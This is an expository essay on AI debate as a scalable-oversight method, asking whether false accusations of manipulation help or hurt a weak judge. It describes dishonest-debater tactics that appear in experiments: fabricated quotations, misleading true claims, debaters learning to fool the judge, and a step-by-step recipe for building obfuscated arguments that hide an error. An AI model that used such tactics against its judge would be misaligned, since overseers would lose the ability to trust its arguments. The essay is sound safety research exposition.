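# False accusations of manipulation in AI debate, and whether arguing about the argument helps a weak judge

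## Debate before a weak judge, and what it means to accuse an opponent of manipulation

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge's verdict decides which of them earns a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI on tasks that people cannot grade unaided. Each debater has a motive to expose the other's errors and tricks, and the judge learns from what they expose. But a debater can also accuse an opponent of misleading the judge when the opponent's argument is fair, and the judge has to assess that accusation with the same limited knowledge that made the debate necessary.

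### Why debate, and why the judge is weak

Developers often train AI systems by having people grade what the systems do. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for the system to imitate. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise success. Neither demonstration nor grading works for harder tasks, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find. In debate, a second system looks for the flaw. Its objection may also be flawed, so the first system can answer, and the exchange continues. The general problem is how to reward the right behaviour when a system's work exceeds what people can efficiently judge. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call this scalable oversight,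 the field's usual name for it.

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury. In its example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge knew neither fact beforehand but can weigh each one on hearing it. The debaters follow a single line of dispute to a point the judge can settle, without listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali.

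The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, but they also support it with an analogy from complexity theory. In that analogy, a judge with limited computing power can settle much harder problems by watching optimal debate than by checking answers alone.

A judge can be weak because it lacks information or because it lacks ability, and experiments have used both kinds. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges had limited access to a source text, so they could not look up a disputed fact themselves and debaters quoted evidence to them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer, but chose judges that were worse than the debaters at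 such problems and might not work out what followed from the facts. In one pairing, the debater could solve 62.5% of a set of logic puzzles on its own and the judge could solve 12.5%.

### Training a model, answering a question, and the two main formats

In the 2018 game, which is zero-sum, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

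A developer who trains with debate repeats this over many questions, and a learning algorithm makes whatever earned reward more likely the next time. Usually one model plays both sides. The developer hopes that training approaches an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own) in which both debaters are honest. After training, the model can answer without a debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about Google DeepMind's experiments, describes keeping only the first debater's opening answer at deployment.

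A user can also run a single debate to decide whether to believe a particular answer. The user wants the verdict itself, so a false accusation that wins does its harm immediately. The harm is less direct in training, where the fair answer loses reward, the accuser gains it, and the model learns from both. People who agree that critics lie can still disagree about how much this worsens the model's later answers.

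Formats differ mainly in whether both debaters offer an answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the two-answer format, in which the human approves one answer and so rewards the system that gave it. The questions can range from which restaurant to visit to which of two immigration policies is better for society. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own positions, even the same one, so that neither has to lie. Some experiments assign sides anyway, because telling one debater to lie makes it easy to measure how often the honest one wins.

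In the propose-and-critique format, only the proposer gives an answer, and the critic attacks it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the DeepMind post, trained a model this way on competition-style mathematics. A smaller model judged each debate by voting eight times. The proposer's reward was the fraction of votes it won, *r*, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, so if the proposer won six of the eight votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. If the critic concedes that a correct solution is correct and the judge agrees, the critic receives 0, so it has to find something to object to if it is to avoid losing.

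Who speaks last and whether the critic may agree with the proposer both matter a good deal for accusations in this format. In the shorter version that Kenton and colleagues ran, the debate ended with the critique, so the proposer could not answer an accusation. A longer version added a rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues let the critic endorse or reject the proposer's answer, and both debaters could win or lose together, which gives the critic less reason to invent a complaint.

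### Five accusations

A debater can make object-level claims, which are about the question under debate ("The drug does not work"), or meta-level claims, which are about how the opponent is arguing ("My opponent's description of the drug misleads you"). Only the second example is an accusation of manipulation, and it can succeed even when the opponent's answer is right.

The 2018 proposal gave such accusations a lot of force. Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other player reveals, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* also attributes to them a stricter rule, that judges automatically vote against a debater whom the opponent has caught in a lie. Short debates would be impossible if every point needed a reply, so a debater needs to find only one flaw in the opponent's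 case, and under these rules can win by discrediting one sentence.

What the judge would need in order to assess an accusation depends on what the accuser alleges. Suppose the question is whether a patient should take a preventive drug, and both debaters have read a clinical trial report that the judge cannot see.

The accuser may allege that a sentence the opponent quoted does not appear in the report. Anyone with the report could check this narrow claim, but a judge without it has only one debater's word against the other's. Critics do exploit this sort of gap. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, the critic routinely fabricated direct quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem.

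An allegation of inconsistency is different because the judge may already have the evidence. If a debater said early on that the trial lasted five years and later that it lasted two, the judge can scroll back and compare the two statements. Irving and colleagues treat switching arguments as an admission of defeat. In the vacation debate, Alice should lose if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii after hearing about Bali.

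The charge that an opponent has used true statements to create a false impression is harder to assess. The 2018 experiments contain a clear example. The debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, but a dishonest debater could mislead the judge by selecting pixels along the lower curve of a 5 so that it looked like a 6. In the drug debate, a debater might do the same by choosing which patients or time periods to cite, or how to express a percentage.

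A debater may also complain that the opponent's argument is too tangled to check. For example, the opponent might offer a forty-step reanalysis of the trial data, and the accuser might say it was deliberately made impossible to follow. A correct reanalysis can also take forty steps, but sometimes the accuser is right and still can't name a wrong step. This can happen with what the literature calls an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate.

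The last kind of accusation is that the opponent is trying to deceive the judge. Irving and colleagues rely on it when they discuss an AI that tries to manipulate a human through text alone. They write that if Alice tries this, Bob can win by pointing it out. But intent rarely shows in what the judge reads. Kenton and colleagues, for example, had both debaters reason in private and showed the judge only the finished statements. A proposer told to answer wrongly still sometimes let slip lines such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", though a competent deceiver would avoid doing so.

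Real accusations of manipulation tend to combine a claim that a statement is misleading with a claim about the speaker's intent. "He is trying to fool you with that percentage" alleges both that the percentage implies something misleading and that the speaker intends it to. Evidence for one claim is at best weak evidence for the other, because a speaker can mislead by accident and a dishonest speaker can happen to give a fair summary.

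### A drug that "halves the risk"

The debater who favours the drug might say that it "halves the risk" of some illness. The opponent might answer that the phrase is misleading because it makes the benefit look larger than it is. This exchange could arise from two different trial reports.

| | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the drug | 2 in 10,000 | 30% |
| Risk with the drug | 1 in 10,000 | 15% |
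| Relative reduction | 50% | 50% |
| Absolute reduction | 0.01 percentage points | 15 percentage points |
| People treated per illness prevented | 10,000 | about 7 |
| The accusation | fair | false |

"Halves the risk" is literally true in both cases. In case one, a listener who takes it at face value will probably imagine a substantial benefit, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 people who take the drug get nothing from it. In case two, the same listener forms roughly the right idea. The opponent could reasonably ask for the underlying figures in case two as well, but would be wrong to say that the phrase exaggerates the benefit.

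The judge cannot see the report and reads the same words whether the accusation is true or false. If the judge upholds the accusation with probability *p*, then *p* is both the hit rate (the share of true accusations upheld) and the false-alarm rate (the share of false ones upheld). A more suspicious judge raises both rates equally, catching more manipulation but also convicting more fair debaters. To do better, the judge needs information that differs between the two cases.

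A reply from the first debater may not help the judge tell the cases apart. The debater can say "My opponent is smearing an accurate summary" in either case, but it is true only in case two. The opponent can then call the reply a distraction, which starts a regress where each accusation is answered with an accusation about it. The judge could use the underlying figures to tell which case it is, provided that the judge can trust them. If a debater can make them up, the judge is back to comparing two speakers. Irving and colleagues set the condition that whatever the debaters reveal from a hidden source cannot be a lie, and compare a debate without this condition to arguing over a coin flip when nobody ever shows the coin.

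They also noticed that a tool for exposing manipulation can be used to manipulate. Their example is a debater who presents a plausible but unrepresentative outcome of a simulation that involves chance. The opponent can respond with another plausible outcome that points the other way. This exposes the misleading sample, but they concede that it might work equally well as a dishonest attack on a reasonable one.

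How the judge handles the accusation matters too. Elasky and colleagues distinguish a judge who treats the critic's speech as a claim to verify from one who treats it as testimony to summarise. If the critic says it is misleading to claim that a drug "halves the risk", the first judge asks what the risk was to begin with, while the second notes that an expert has raised a concern and rates the drug lower.

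The example raises two questions. The first is whether the opponent in case two scores higher on average by falsely alleging manipulation than by conceding or arguing about the drug itself. The second is whether the dispute over the accusation makes the judge more likely to be right about the drug than before the accusation was made. The dispute can help the judge even when false accusations succeed. Suppose the judge upholds every such accusation, and most debaters who say "halves the risk" are in case one. The judge will then be right more often than a judge who ignores the accusations, although every false accusation wins. If the judge instead dismisses every accusation, the opponent gains nothing by lying about manipulation, but the dispute doesn't help the judge decide about the drug.

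There are three main positions on this. The first is that false accusations lose, because a false accusation is itself a bad argument and the accused can show the judge what is wrong with it. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* relies on a similar assumption, that bad objections can always be exposed just as bad answers can. The second is that arguing about the argument has every weakness of the original dispute, since a debater who can fool the judge about the drug can also fool the judge about the accusation. The third, which Brown-Cohen and Kenton hold, is that training can tolerate false accusations from the critic as long as the pressure of facing the critic makes the proposer's first answer correct and honest.

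## The case that false accusations lose

Irving and colleagues hope that debate has honest equilibria because they think lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with whatever the opponent brings up, while the opponent only has to find one inconsistency. A false accusation of manipulation is also a lie, so it ought to be hard to sustain for the same reason.

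Irving and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry with a game for people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal one pixel in the whole debate. Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims that the animal is a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob needs another explanation. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues played the game only informally, but found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew it. The one-pixel limit also discourages false accusations. If Alice has lied about a colour, Bob can prove it by revealing that pixel, so if he accuses her without revealing it, the judge can infer that he has no proof.

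"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels, and the dishonest one had to name its false digit beforehand, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Without that commitment, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time, because the dishonest one could switch to a different false digit as pixels were revealed. A debater who accuses the other of manipulation has a similar freedom if it can move from one accusation to the next.

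Irving and colleagues would keep statements short to give a debater time to warn the judge about an opponent's manipulation, because they doubt that one short sentence could talk a human into something dangerous. But the warning only helps if the judge can tell it from a false one. The optimistic case is that the judge can, because a debate can narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it alone.

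### From a large dispute to one checkable claim

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 1,000. The answer is 168, but Alice says 170. Bob makes her split the total, and she says that 95 of the primes are in the lower half and 75 in the upper half. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob points to the upper half. Alice then has to split that count, and so on. After about ten halvings they are arguing about one number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Apart from that check, the judge has only had to add and subtract. A range up to a billion would take about thirty halvings.

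A false accusation fails in the same way. If Alice says 168 and Bob accuses her of inflating the upper half, she gives the true counts for the two parts of that half, and he has to say which is wrong. Both are correct, so whichever he picks, he ends up disputing a single number about which Alice is right. Irving and colleagues conclude that Bob has no winning response if Alice tells the truth at the start. The rules help by making Bob say where the error is, so he can't just call Alice's whole way of counting deceptive.

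Less mathematical disputes can sometimes be narrowed to a claim the judge can check, too. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives an example. One debater claims to be able to reverse the "one-way" function on which Bitcoin relies. The other calls this a lie meant to trick the listener. They argue in jargon that the judge can't follow, until the accuser supplies a file of test inputs and predicts that the first debater's program will fail on at least one of them or run for more than an hour. The first debater hands over the code, the judge runs it, and it fails. If the accusation had been false, the code would have worked and the accuser would have lost. The judge can settle the dispute without learning whether the first debater meant to deceive anyone.

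Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a computer needs to solve different kinds of problem. They replace the human judge with a program, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If *H* answers questions by itself, it can solve the problems in the class P. If Alice proposes an answer and *H* only checks it, the class is NP, which includes many problems whose solutions seem hard to find but are easy to check. Now let Bob reply. Alice wins on question *q* if she has some statement *x* that *H* accepts whatever Bob says in reply:

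∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

The symbol ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every". Each extra statement adds another such symbol to the formula and lets the judge settle harder problems. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

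In the board game Go, for example, a novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, because that depends on a vast tree of possible continuations. But if two strong players play on from that move, the novice can count the score at the end. That single path is evidence about the whole tree, because each player had an incentive to steer towards the branches where the other was weakest.

Irving and colleagues say that these are only analogies, and they name two simplifications: the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the judge, though limited, makes no errors. The second removes most of what people mean by manipulation. The program *H* can accept a bad answer if neither debater points out the flaw, but flattery, ominous phrasing or an unfounded smear can't make it miscalculate. So the theorem gives much more support to the hope that debate can help a sound judge decide questions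 it couldn't decide alone than to the hope that debate can protect a gullible one.

### Explaining why an accusation is bad

Abram Demski tries to fill this gap in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He assumes that the judge makes mistakes and asks whether debate can correct them. He uses "dishonest" to describe manipulative arguments, which look valid to a person on first reading but are bad. In one of his examples, a person uses an AI to plan a delivery route and approves any route the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking its length. The person can correct this mistake once someone explains it.

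He starts from a conjecture by Stuart Armstrong, who asked in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* whether a future could violate human values in a way that nobody could ever explain to a human. Armstrong thought this was almost impossible by definition. Human values come from humans, so it is hard to see how something could violate them if no summary of the violation could mean anything to us.

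If Armstrong is right, every bad proposal has what Demski calls a defeater, an explanation that would convince the judge to reject it. Developers might then try to train an AI to find defeaters. But that AI would learn to produce clever objections to almost anything, and nobody could tell which were valid. This is the problem of false accusations, and Demski answers it by extending the assumption. If an objection is bad, someone can explain why, and if that explanation is bad, someone can explain that too. The same assumption covers accusations of manipulation, so when Bob falsely says that Alice is misleading the judge, Alice can explain what is wrong with his accusation.

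Demski doesn't claim that the assumption is clearly true. It also seems more likely to hold for values than for facts. What a trial found about a drug doesn't depend on what people can understand, so an argument might misrepresent the trial in a way that no explanation could help a particular judge see.

A commenter on the post raised a related difficulty. For the judge to reject a bad argument, someone has to be able to describe the flaw in simple terms, and the judge has to see that the description fits the argument. Demski's assumption seems to provide only the description. In the drug debate, "that phrase exaggerates the benefit" describes a flaw clearly, but it fits only one of the two trial reports, and the judge has trouble telling which.

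### Getting the last word

Even if every bad accusation has an answer, a dishonest debater might have a convincing response to that answer. In the comments on Demski's post, Rohin Shah argued that if chains of reply end before the debate does, the honest side will eventually make a statement to which no convincing dishonest reply exists. The honest side would then always win, and honesty would be the only equilibrium. Demski agreed that this follows.

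The reasoning works backwards from the end of the debate. In the version of the drug debate where the risk falls from 30% to 15%, Bob's accusation is false. Alice says the drug halves the risk. Bob says her phrase misleads the judge because the benefit is tiny. Alice replies that 30 of every 100 patients fell ill without the drug and 15 with it. Suppose the judge can check these figures against the trial report, and nothing Bob could add would change the judge's mind.

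At the last step, Alice has a true reply that the judge will accept, so she gives it and wins. One step earlier, Bob can foresee her reply, so he knows that the accusation won't win him the debate. At the first step, Alice can foresee that his accusation would fail, so the risk of being accused gives her no reason to avoid an accurate summary.

If the risk instead falls from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, Bob's accusation is true. Alice can reply that he is smearing her, but the judge can look at the report and see that he is right. Bob therefore gains by making the accusation, and because Alice can foresee this, she does better to open with the absolute numbers. With one more statement and a way to check it, the judge can tell the true accusation from the false one, so the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero.

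All this depends on where the debate stops. If it ends after Bob speaks, Alice never gives the figures and the judge has to guess again. If Bob has a convincing fourth statement, for example that Alice's figures come from an unusually sick group of patients, Alice needs a fifth. This is why Shah requires the longest possible chain to be shorter than the debate.

The argument shows that a false accusation loses, but it doesn't show that nobody will make one. When Alice is right and only one side can win, Bob loses whether he accuses her or concedes, so he might as well accuse her in case she answers badly. Demski noticed this temptation and proposed a different scoring rule partly because of it. Shah was less troubled. He accepted that the second player might do whatever gave it some chance of winning, but thought developers could still use the first player, whose best policy is to be honest.

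### What has to be true of the debate

The optimistic case holds only if chains of replies end, debaters can find the right reply and have enough turns to give it, and the judge recognises it.

Researchers can at least partly measure whether chains end. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion after different statements. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of the debate, debate isn't working. In the prime-counting game the halvings have to run out, but nothing guarantees that ordinary arguments will end. Shah pointed out that if every honest argument also had a convincing dishonest reply, nothing in the game would distinguish honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring rule that relies on the judge could make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski was reluctant to assume that such replies don't exist. He preferred to think that a clever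 enough adversary could find a convincing reply to anything, but that dishonest replies are harder to find than honest ones. That may be realistic, but it makes the argument depend on which tactics an AI happens to discover in training, and Demski said that spelling this out somewhat lowered his confidence in debate.

An honest debater can also struggle to find the right reply. Irving and colleagues assume that the two sides are roughly equal in strength, as they are when one model plays both. Elasky and colleagues cite some encouraging experiments with present models, whose critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the models also invented some flaws. But equal strength may not be enough against obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) points out that a dishonest debater can build one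 with little computation, while an honest opponent could refute it only by solving an intractable problem. Someone who knew where the flaw was could explain it, so the honest debater may lose even if Demski's assumption holds.

In *Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that for any problem an ordinary program can solve in *T* steps, there are debate rules under which the honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* steps and the human makes a constant number of judgements. Under these rules, the honest debater is much more likely to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They left open the problem of obfuscated arguments, along with questions that human judges systematically get wrong. The 2025 prover-estimator protocol dealt with obfuscated arguments for problems that can be split so that small errors in the parts don't overturn the conclusion.

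*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest current version. It proves that, for the same stable problems, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best policy whatever the other does. In the paper's example, both sides agree that a statistical assumption is justified if most papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says two thirds of the papers do. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at most half of them do, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is. If he picks at random from the two thirds she listed, his chance of picking a misdescribed paper is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or one in four.

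The debate can then continue inside the paper that Bob picked. With three such levels, and 99 sub-claims for each claim, there would be 970,299 claims at the bottom. Bob catches Alice in at least one run in 64 on average, so he is almost certain to catch her at least once in a few hundred runs.

If Alice says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support her, one bad paper would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob object that her argument is too fragile, and she loses if he shows that it is. This is an accusation about how Alice is arguing, but the judge can verify it from her own tally and the rule that both sides accepted. If Bob falsely says that a two-thirds majority depends on a single paper, his objection fails. However, Alice can also lose when her conclusion is true, if she can't find a less fragile argument for it. Li and colleagues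 treat the human judge as a function that returns an answer to each final question, so they don't model a debater who corrupts the judge.

Running out of turns is less of a problem than the drug example suggests, at least for calculations. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study a debate where Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, then looks up that step's two inputs and Alice's result. For a calculation with *s* steps, this takes log₂ *s* + 3 bits of reading, or about 23 bits for a million steps. If Bob accuses a correct step, Alice wins without having to reply, because Bob has told the judge where to look and the judge can see that the step is correct. The proof again assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes.

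A misleading argument may contain no wrong step, though. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater who has to reach the correct verdict can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame and order them. They study the doubly-efficient rules in a setting where Alice states a probability at each step. If Bob challenges her, the judge rules against her only when her estimate is off by at least a set tolerance, so she can shade every estimate slightly and still win. They calculate that this shading can give the judge information about something the debate was not supposed to address, and that the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They measure information rather than false beliefs, so they haven't shown that a person would be misled. But their setting complicates the optimistic case, because the tolerance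 that protects fair debaters from petty accusations also means that Bob should expect to lose if he challenges one of these small slants, even though he is right that Alice is slanting her estimates.

Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can overcome it. They asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, showed them a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked again. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, but did not improve when a single AI argued for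 one answer. So people can often recognise the better case when it contradicts what they believed, though more than four in ten still chose the false statement.

Results were less consistent for the weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that might be due to chance. These debates were about facts, not accusations of manipulation, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a judge would recognise a good reply to a false accusation.

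Training makes the judge's task harder, because the debaters get many chances to learn what fools it. Kenton and colleagues expect that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. If Bob has learned to do this, Alice can give the correct figures and still lose. The backward argument then fails at its last step, and Bob no longer has a reason to hold back the accusation.

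## The case that arguing about the argument inherits every weakness

Those who hope false accusations will lose are relying on the judge to recognise a good reply. Sceptics doubt the judge will, because a dispute about manipulation is another debate in front of the same judge.

### When every argument has a convincing reply

Rohin Shah's argument that honesty wins works only if chains of replies end in time. In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he and Abram Demski also discussed the worst case, where every statement, honest or dishonest, has a reply that would convince the judge.

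The debaters can base their strategies only on which statements they can make and how the judge reacts, so for every honest strategy there is another that sometimes lies and scores just as well. Honesty can still be an equilibrium, but the judge can't score the debate in a way that makes it the only one. Demski accepted this for players who are clever enough.

Shah suspected that such debates would go one of two ways. Either the first player says something and the second concedes, or both keep producing arbitrary replies until the last speaker wins, if the debate ends at all. Suppose Bob has the last turn in the drug debate and uses it to say that Alice's figures come from an unusually sick group of patients. The judge sides with Bob whether or not his accusation is true, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 100%. If Alice gets one more turn, she wins regardless of what the trial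 showed, and both rates fall to zero.

Demski had hoped that a different scoring rule would help. In his version, the judge decides after each statement whether it defeats the one before. If it does, the player who made it gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, and the points add up over the debate. He chose 2 because a penalty of 1 wouldn't deter false accusations. Bob would gain a point for a false accusation and lose it only if Alice refuted him. If there is a chance *p* that the debate stops before she can, he expects to gain 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*, so he should always accuse. With a penalty of 2, he expects 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so he loses points on average if *p* is less than 1/2.

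However, Alice faces the same penalty. She gains 1 point for refuting the accusation, but then loses 2 if Bob has a convincing retort. If the chance of that is *q*, her expected score is 1 − 2*q*. When *q* is above one half, she does better to concede to an accusation she knows is false. Shah raised this problem for the case where a player opens with a lie, because the opponent may stay silent to avoid being punished for exposing it. Demski agreed the flaw was serious, and eventually admitted that he had little argument for preferring his rule to ordinary win-or-lose scoring.

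Demski also gave an example of a false accusation in which the accuser never identifies the error. Player 1 argues that 2 + 2 = 4 by breaking the sum into three smaller ones. Player 2 says the answer is 5. When asked which of the three smaller sums is wrong, Player 2 says it doesn't know, since checking everything behind them might take a long time, but something must be wrong because its own argument gives 5. It then challenges Player 1 to find the mistake in Player 2's argument. If Player 1 tries, Player 2 can keep splitting its argument into further pieces so that the debate never reaches the contradiction. The trick would fail here because any judge can add 2 and 2, but it is much harder to dismiss when the judge can't work out the answer.

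### An error that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano kept finding ways for the dishonest debater to win and changing the rules to stop them. One trick was to make a series of correct claims that together gave a misleading impression. The honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute, but none of them was false. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported, so the honest debater could dispute the overall impression. They list this "meta-debate" as a solution to misleading implications, but they had no solution for obfuscated arguments.

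They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The question is whether any smaller prime divides it. The correct answer is yes, and quick tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. The honest debater runs one of these tests and gives a two-step proof that it is reliable. The first step is that a lemma is true, and the second is that, if so, the test is always right when it calls a number composite.

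The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. It picks a number *X* and makes two claims, that no prime factor is below *X* and that none is above it. It chooses *X* so that, as far as either debater can tell, the error is equally likely to be in each claim.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the claims is false, but not which. In the prime-counting game, Bob could always point to the half that Alice had miscounted, because he could count the primes himself. Here, a debater who could always point to the correct half could find the smaller factor by halving the range about a thousand times. Nobody knew how to factor RSA-2048, so the honest debater can't reliably pick the correct half.

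The dishonest debater can say the same thing about the proof that the test is reliable. It claims not to know whether the lemma or the inference from it is wrong, but says that one of them must be, because its own argument shows that the number is prime. If the judge asks for more detail, both debaters can split their steps into smaller ones. Whichever step the judge looks at, one debater says it is correct and the other says it is probably correct but has a small chance of being the faulty one.

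Checking a few steps barely helps. Suppose each argument has a million steps, the flawed one contains a single error, and the judge checks 100 steps at random. The sound argument always passes, but the flawed one also passes 99.99% of the time. The judge could check every step, but Barnes and Christiano point out that a complicated debate would then be unnecessary. Both debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

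This makes it hard for a weak judge to assess the accusation "your argument contains a hidden error". The accusation is true of one argument and false of the other, but the accuser can use the same words against both and give the same excuse for not naming the error. A judge who always upholds the accusation will reject sound arguments whenever they are long, and one who always dismisses it will accept any lie that is complicated enough.

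Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular example would be a problem in practice. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that errors in a proof are much easier to find than prime factors. The opponent's failure to find an error would then be good evidence that the proof has none, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would be very weak evidence that none exists. Judges could also learn to reject arguments that only assert there is no factor in one place after another. A commenter asked why the judge couldn't just check every step of the honest debater's proof, which is a fair question about a proof this short.

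### How to build an argument like this

The method is easiest to see in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, *F*. It picks some statement *A* that both debaters think has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If *A* is true, the second claim is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false and the second is true. Exactly one of the claims is wrong, but neither debater knows which, because neither knows whether *A* is true.

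The debater can defend each of these claims in the same way. To defend *A*, it picks another uncertain statement, *B*, and claims both that *B* implies *A* and that if *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true. Defending the second claim with another statement, *C*, gives four claims. Exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and after twenty there are more than a million, but still only one is false.

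A judge would notice if a debater defended a claim about icebergs with an unrelated coin toss. In a debate held in ordinary language, the debater therefore looks for a relevant sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The sub-claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say. It also has to be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it helps support the answer. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and implies the answer, then repeats the process. Eventually it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

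As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could make such dishonest arguments for every physics question they were studying, including ones about melting icebergs, a ball on a string and a train on a circular track. They looked for features that would give these arguments away. One was that a debater would not really have reached its answer by such a strange route, but that is often true of honest debaters too. An expert who relies on trained intuition has to replace it with a long explicit argument before a layperson can check anything. One honest argument contained about 30 claims when less than half of it had been laid out. The sharpest disagreement at the end of any branch was over whether a claim was nearly 100% likely or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

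### Debating whether an argument is obfuscated

A commenter suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument had been built to hide an error. A reply agreed that this was the obvious next step, but said the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend in a debate. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that one way of setting up a problem will get messy while another will be clean. That feeling may be reliable, but the physicist learned it from examples and can't break it down into steps a layperson could check. A judge that can't assess this kind of intuition about physics is unlikely to do better with an intuition that an argument hides an error.

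The new debate is about whether the accuser should have been able to find the error. If it should have, its failure to name one suggests the accusation is false. In the drug debate, Bob might say that Alice's forty-step reanalysis of the trial contains a mistake he can't locate. Alice might answer that any competent statistician would have found it. Barnes and Christiano say that obfuscation remains a problem whenever the honest side can't establish this sort of point. They say this can happen because the point is false, because the honest side doesn't know whether it's true, or because the honest side knows but can't convey its reasons.

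Barnes and Christiano suggest that researchers could either find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find errors, or look for reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without debating each answer. Prover-estimator debate later took the first approach. For the debates they were running in 2020, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few. They believed many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

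*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post to *Doubly-Efficient Debate*, tries to extend its method and runs into the same difficulty. It considers an AI that solves a problem in steps too large for a person to judge. Suppose there are 1,000 of these steps and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain. Writing everything out would take a million steps. If Alice instead lists the 1,000 large steps, Bob picks a bad one, and Alice expands only that one, the debate takes about 2,000. But if Alice lists 1,000 claims that neither of them can assess, and only one is false, Bob has to examine them all and the method no longer saves any work.

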